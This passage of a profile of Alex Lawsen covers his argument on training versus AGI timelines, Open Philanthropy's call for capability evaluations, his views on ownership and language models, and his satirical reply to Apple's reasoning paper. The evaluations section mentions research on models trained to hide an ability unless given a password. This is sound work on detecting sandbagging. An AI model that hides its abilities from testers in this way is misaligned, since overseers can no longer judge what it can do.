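| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 years | 1.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 years | 2.5 times | 6.5 times |

This calculation leaves out learning on the job. Someone who starts work now will also improve, so the person who trains first has to become that much better than a colleague with several years' experience. Lawsen accepted that doing the work is often the best preparation for it. He said that if you want to be a research engineer on an alignment team, and a team you respect offers you that job, you should take it.

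Other omitted considerations favour training. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen (2023) pointed out that a PhD is closer to a junior research job than to further schooling, since students produce research during it, and that some careers are nearly closed to people without one. He also thought work after AGI would probably have some value.

That post, which began as a forum note in February 2023, includes Lawsen's own calculation of how much of a career's value would remain after a six-year delay. At the time, Metaculus forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive more than six years later, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived under the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45%, of a career's value, so it would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled your impact. This treats a career as worth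 the same whether AGI comes one year or thirty years after you finish training. Lawsen told readers not to take the forecast at face value. He thought the particular PhD, including how supportive the supervisor was, mattered more than the date of AGI, and that many people shouldn't do a PhD on any timeline.

He had two more reasons for patience. One was that experienced people become more valuable as a field grows, because they can direct newcomers. The other, which he called controversial, was that most useful alignment work will happen very close to AGI, when researchers can see what it will look like. On that view, if AGI is ten years away, you could reasonably spend seven or eight years preparing and two or three working.

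But nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and still being in training when it does is worse if the last years matter most. If only work in the final two years before AGI counts, the threshold for ten years of training falls from 2.5 to 2 when there is a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. When the chance is 90%, the threshold rises from 6.5 to about 9.6, because you would probably still be training when the important work happened.

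Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied that Lawsen had badly understated the case for urgency. He said the AI safety community was probably growing by more than 40% a year, so one extra person made a much bigger difference early on. Todd estimated that a year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as a year a decade later. If the value of a year's work falls at a steady rate consistent with that estimate, the threshold for ten years of training at even odds rises from 2.5 to between 6 and 20.

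Todd also argued that research has to happen in sequence, so 100 people working for one year achieve far less than ten people working for ten. And since people can do more if AGI comes soon, they should give that case extra weight. If short, medium and long timelines each had a probability of a third, the best split of effort might be 70%, 15% and 15%.

Lawsen agreed that the growth of the field belonged in the model, but said he had left out many other things, several of which supported the opposite conclusion. Someone who does a PhD mostly gives up their least skilled years, whereas an organiser who starts later gives up work of the same quality. He also noted that it's easier to leave a PhD than to get into one. Todd accepted that some work gets more valuable closer to AGI.

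Another commenter, Tristan Cook, objected that if timelines have shortened, fewer people should do PhDs, so applicants should need a better fit than before. Lawsen doubted that it made sense to decide centrally how many people should take each path. This doesn't really answer Cook, because an individual can raise their own standard without a central plan.

Lawsen's claim is strongest for a year or two of training, which needs to make you only 20% to 40% more useful per year. For a decade of training, the answer depends mostly on how quickly the value of extra work is falling, and neither he nor Todd had a good estimate of that.

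### The advice in 2026

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have shortened since 2023, and 80,000 Hours has described its shift towards AI as a bet that might fail. Todd still doesn't tell everyone to act as if AGI were three years away. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that younger people should generally plan for AGI to arrive somewhat later, in the early 2030s, while people with established careers can focus on the shortest timelines. Someone who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A gain that large would pass most of the thresholds above, but it would come from working in government, so the example supports starting a job at least as much as it supports a long course of study. In *Your Biggest Lever*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Todd also argued that all but the most extreme short timelines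 leave time to get into a better position.

The recommended route has become much shorter, though. Todd described a way into AI safety that takes about three months. You read the basics, choose a broad kind of role, ask people in the field what they need, and apply widely to jobs and fellowships, with a small project to show employers if you have time. For people who get no offers, the advice is to spend one or two years learning a useful skill wherever they can. Timing alone now makes a long PhD harder to justify, since someone who starts a six-year PhD in 2027 will finish in 2033. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* still recommends a machine learning PhD from a top-ten programme to people who could get in and want to lead research, and says strong software engineers can apply for some research jobs immediately.

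Lawsen doesn't appear to have publicly revised his 2023 position. His argument about senior people may have become stronger, since Todd expects many organisations to employ fewer junior staff and more managers who each oversee many AI agents. An experienced researcher could then direct both newcomers and AI agents. But if there are fewer junior jobs, it will be harder to gain experience.

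## Funding AI governance and judging evidence about AI capabilities

Little about Lawsen's grantmaking is public. Nobody appears to have publicly credited him with a particular grant, though his colleague Catherine, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as cb, wrote in November 2025 that they had worked together on large, complex grants. The best public example of his funding work is a request for proposals from early 2025.

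### The call for better capability evaluations

In March 2025, Lawsen recommended a request for proposals to evaluation researchers, almost certainly Open Philanthropy's call on capability evaluations, which was open until 1 April. Coefficient Giving's *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the text of the call, credits Catherine Brewer with most of the drafting, "in collaboration with Alex Lawsen". According to cb, Lawsen gave detailed feedback on its scope, framing and writing.

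The call started from "if-then commitments", in which a company promises to take steps such as pausing training or tightening security if its models become capable enough to be dangerous. People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can still agree on such a promise. But it only works if someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold, and Open Philanthropy worried that the tests weren't good enough. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen add that testing is worth funding because AI companies can't fully predict what a model will be able to do until they have built it.

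Open Philanthropy wanted to fund harder benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models), research on how to run and interpret evaluations, and ways for outsiders to test models without making them easier to steal. According to Open Philanthropy's *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, grants ranged from $200,000 to $5 million, and anyone could apply.

An earlier call, for benchmarks of AI agents, had led to $25 million in grants. The British and American AI safety institutes used two of the resulting benchmarks to test models before release. But on one of the two, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet already did at least as well as humans in two of the five categories. Also, many existing tests could only rule danger out. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work probably can't help anyone make a weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either. Open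 Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would be strong evidence of danger.

A benchmark proposal had to meet five criteria. It needed a direct link to a catastrophic risk, and it had to test agents, meaning AI systems that pursue complex goals with little supervision. Scores had to reflect real-world performance. The tasks had to be hard, which probably meant challenging world-class experts and taking them days. Finally, the work had to follow good scientific practice, for example by keeping some tasks private so that models couldn't train on them.

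Suppose a university team asks for $900,000 to build 20 simulated company networks and test whether an AI agent can break into each one and steal a file. The proposal fits what the funder wanted, since the funder named cyberattack as one of the capabilities to test and wanted tests of whole attacks. A quiz about hacking would be much weaker evidence, because a model can answer the questions correctly without being able to put the steps together. The team's hardest job would be to show that success against a simulation predicts success against a real company, whose staff might notice and respond.

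Hard tasks make the human comparison expensive. If three experts each spend three days on each of 20 networks, the comparison takes 180 days of work, or $180,000 at $1,000 a day. Twenty networks also give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. If the agent breaks into ten, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 20), or about 11 percentage points, so its true success rate could easily be anywhere from 28% to 72%. Using 80 networks would halve the standard error but raise the cost of the experts to $720,000. Giving partial credit for each stage of an attack would get more information from the same 20 networks, and the funder listed finer grading as a bonus.

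Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, a separate and broader call, suggests asking whether any of the most plausible results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. (Lawsen's advice on testing a career is similar.) The hacking benchmark's results would have such implications if a company has promised better security once its models can match a particular kind of attacker, and the team calibrates the benchmark's scores to that attacker. Applicants also had to show that they understood the main risks of their project. One risk of the hacking benchmark is that developers might train their models to do well on it, which would make them better at hacking.

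The team would face a lot of competition. A week before the deadline, the forum post *Evals projects I'd like to see* said many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but the other two areas still had plenty of easy opportunities. It suggested training a model to hide an ability unless the user supplies a password, then seeing whether testers can bring out the ability without the password. Since the researchers know the ability is there, they can measure how much the testers' methods miss. The post's author was most excited about secure access for outside evaluators.

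### Short timelines, rejections and the supply of grantmakers

Lawsen's present team looks for projects suited to short timelines. It was new in November 2025, when *Open Phil's GCR team is growing* (Rosenfeld and maura, 2025) advertised for a chief of staff to help Claire Zabel find such projects and get them started.

Lawsen has said little in public about which AI company policies he favours or how he decides on grants. The closest substitute is a late 2025 job advert from Coefficient Giving, *Program Officer / Senior Program Officer, Safety Framework Development and Implementation*. It doesn't mention him, so it is evidence of the funder's priorities, not his opinions. The new hire would support organisations that work with AI companies on safety, such as METR and Apollo Research, and shared tools such as Inspect, free software for running evaluations. They would spend most of their time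 planning new projects and finding people to run them, and much less on assessing applications. Coefficient Giving thought this work could help even if AI timelines were short. Companies can change their policies faster than legislatures can pass laws, but they can also reverse those changes just as quickly.

One of Lawsen's colleagues has warned that applicants cannot tell from a rejection why their proposal was turned down, and that most of the guesses he had heard were wrong. Open Philanthropy rejects the vast majority of proposals, sometimes because another donor suits the project better or because staff have other priorities that quarter. It also told applicants to the evaluations call not to expect feedback on their first short form.

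A rejection is weak evidence that a proposal is bad. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposals are good and the funder supports only ten, all of them good. Thirty of the 90 it rejects are also good, so a rejection lowers the chance that a proposal is good from 40% to 33%.

Some good projects also go without money because nobody has time to investigate them. Peter Favaloro, who makes grants for technical AI safety research, said that a shortage of grantmakers had held back Open Philanthropy's funding in that area for a year or two. He also said that his team had looked for projects it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent ones that were ready to start. The team then hired more people, and Open Philanthropy expected its technical safety grants to grow from $40 million in 2024 to more than $130 million in 2025. The expected growth fits Favaloro's explanation, but Open Philanthropy also launched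 a large open call in that period, which may have brought in better proposals.

Approval also took time. According to cb, senior staff had to sign off on grants and were very busy, so junior grantmakers spent longer on each investigation to make their cases easy to approve. In May 2026, she added that her account of the funder's slowness was out of date.

### Ownership and language models

Lawsen's newsletter post on ownership is partly about the same problem of scarce senior time. As a first approximation, he defines ownership as a person's output divided by the effort their manager has to put in. People can take more ownership without asking fewer questions, because "I think we should do X, and here is why I rejected Y and Z" takes a manager much less effort to answer than "What should I do?"

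He also thinks that knowing when to ask for help can matter more than being right. In Lawsen's example, one person gets 90% of high-stakes decisions right and asks for help with 90% of the rest. Another gets 95% right but asks for help with only half of the rest. Over 200 decisions, the first person makes two unchecked errors and asks 18 questions, while the second makes five unchecked errors and asks five questions. The first person is therefore the better choice if an unchecked error is worse than having to answer about four extra questions. This assumes that people ask only about decisions they would otherwise get wrong. In practice they also ask about some they would get right, so the cautious person takes up more of other people's time than in this example.

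Lawsen ended the April 2025 post by saying that language models "kind of suck at ownership". He complained that they would follow a bad instruction without objecting and were terrible at asking for the context they needed. The user therefore had to decide whether the question was the right one and whether to trust the answer.

Lawsen still advises people to use language models a lot. His undated workshop notes, *Getting More Value from Language Models*, recommend explaining a task as you would to a bright generalist who knows nothing about it, and pasting in plenty of background and examples. He suggests having the model interview you, or dictating your thoughts on a walk and having it turn the transcript into a draft. He also suggests giving it transcripts of your meetings and asking how well your staff are likely to think they're doing. He admitted that some of his early blog posts might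 have been quicker to write without a model.

Much of this depends on Lawsen's claim that checking is often easier than writing. If you ask for five versions of an email, from blunt to very polite, you can quickly see which one you want. The claim is less true of technical arguments, which can read well and still be wrong. Claude wrote most of Lawsen's satirical reply to the Apple researchers, and several mistakes got through.

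### The Apple study and Lawsen's reply

*The Illusion of Thinking*, the Apple study that Lawsen's paper answered, tested reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain difficulty, according to the abstract quoted by Willison (2025) in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. As the puzzles got harder, the models did more working up to a point, then did less, even though they had room for more. Shin (2025), in a journal club post also called *The Illusion of Thinking*, thought the most striking result was that models failed at about the same point even when the prompt contained a procedure for solving the puzzle.

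That puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *N* discs, you move the top *N* − 1 out of the way, move the largest, and then move the others on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives a minimum of 2^*N* − 1 moves.

Lawsen's first objection, in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), was that models run out of room to write down every move. He estimated that each move takes ten tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

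| Discs | Minimum moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect answer if each token is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.004% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Practically zero |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Practically zero |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can list all the moves for up to 12 discs, and one limited to 100,000 can do so for up to 13. No model with those limits could have listed the moves for 15 discs, so it was unfair to count not doing so as a failure of reasoning. But most of the models failed before nine discs, and the full list for nine takes only about 5,000 tokens.

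The first version of the paper explained this by assuming that a model had to repeat the whole list of moves so far at every step. Eight discs would then need 10 × (1 + 2 + … + 255) = 326,400 tokens, and models would run out of tokens at seven or eight discs, close to where they failed. Readers pointed out that models don't work this way. The text also gave a figure of five tokens per move, but the formulas used ten.

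Lawsen corrected both errors but kept the conclusion. The revised paper argues that models choose to stop early, and quotes one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". One quotation from a Twitter user's experiment can't show that models chose to stop in most of the failures.

His second objection was that Apple's automatic scoring couldn't distinguish a model that was unable to solve a puzzle from one that didn't write out every move. He asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The Decoder reported that Lawrence Chan of METR separately made much the same point and asked why anyone should judge a model without the tools it normally has.

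The disagreement is partly about whether following a long procedure by hand counts as reasoning. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models had probably seen the program many times in training. They knew the method well enough to write the program, but in Apple's test they couldn't reliably carry it out. Shin compared this to a program that works on its first pass through a loop and fails on its hundredth, which no programmer would accept. But Shin also noted that Apple gave the procedure for only one of the four puzzles, and allowed the models to use it without requiring them to.

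Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of ability, as the last column of the table shows. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong and one mistake spoils the answer, a model will usually solve the puzzle with five discs and almost never with ten. A model that noticed and corrected its mistakes would do better.

The third objection was the strongest. In River Crossing, pairs of characters must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet Apple tested models on such cases and marked the models as failing. The models also did poorly on the solvable cases, where Shin reports that they began to fail soon after the simplest ones.

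Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called the reply an "error-ridden joke" and said that Apple's findings still looked basically correct. That seems right for long lists of moves by the models Apple tested. He also concluded that AI was suspect on any unfamiliar problem, but he was judging the systems of mid-2025, and much stronger models have since made that conclusion out of date. Apple tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, so its results are a poor guide to how current models would do on the same puzzles.

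### How the joke spread

People took the satire seriously almost immediately. On 13 June 2025, *Research* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) presented it as an attempt to debunk Apple. The abstract of a follow-up paper, quoted in *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (Economist Writing Every Day, 2025), called it "a compelling critique".

Many commenters assumed that the mistakes were Claude's hallucinations. Lawsen replied in a footnote to the revised version that a human reader of the draft had suggested the assumption about repeating every move, and that Claude's own draft had used the simpler count. Lawsen himself had spotted the impossible puzzles. He removed Claude as an author because the site hosting the paper didn't allow AI authors, but wrote that it had done enough to be listed first.

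Lawsen told his newsletter readers that going viral had been "kind of scary". When he learned how many serious submissions were about as bad as his joke, he concluded that he had "messed up" (quoted by Kellogg).

The correction spread more slowly than the paper. In November 2025, Shin's journal club was still discussing the paper as a rebuttal by Anthropic researchers, until a colleague at Anthropic explained the joke. Shin added a correction but kept the club's own criticisms of the Apple study, which didn't depend on the paper.
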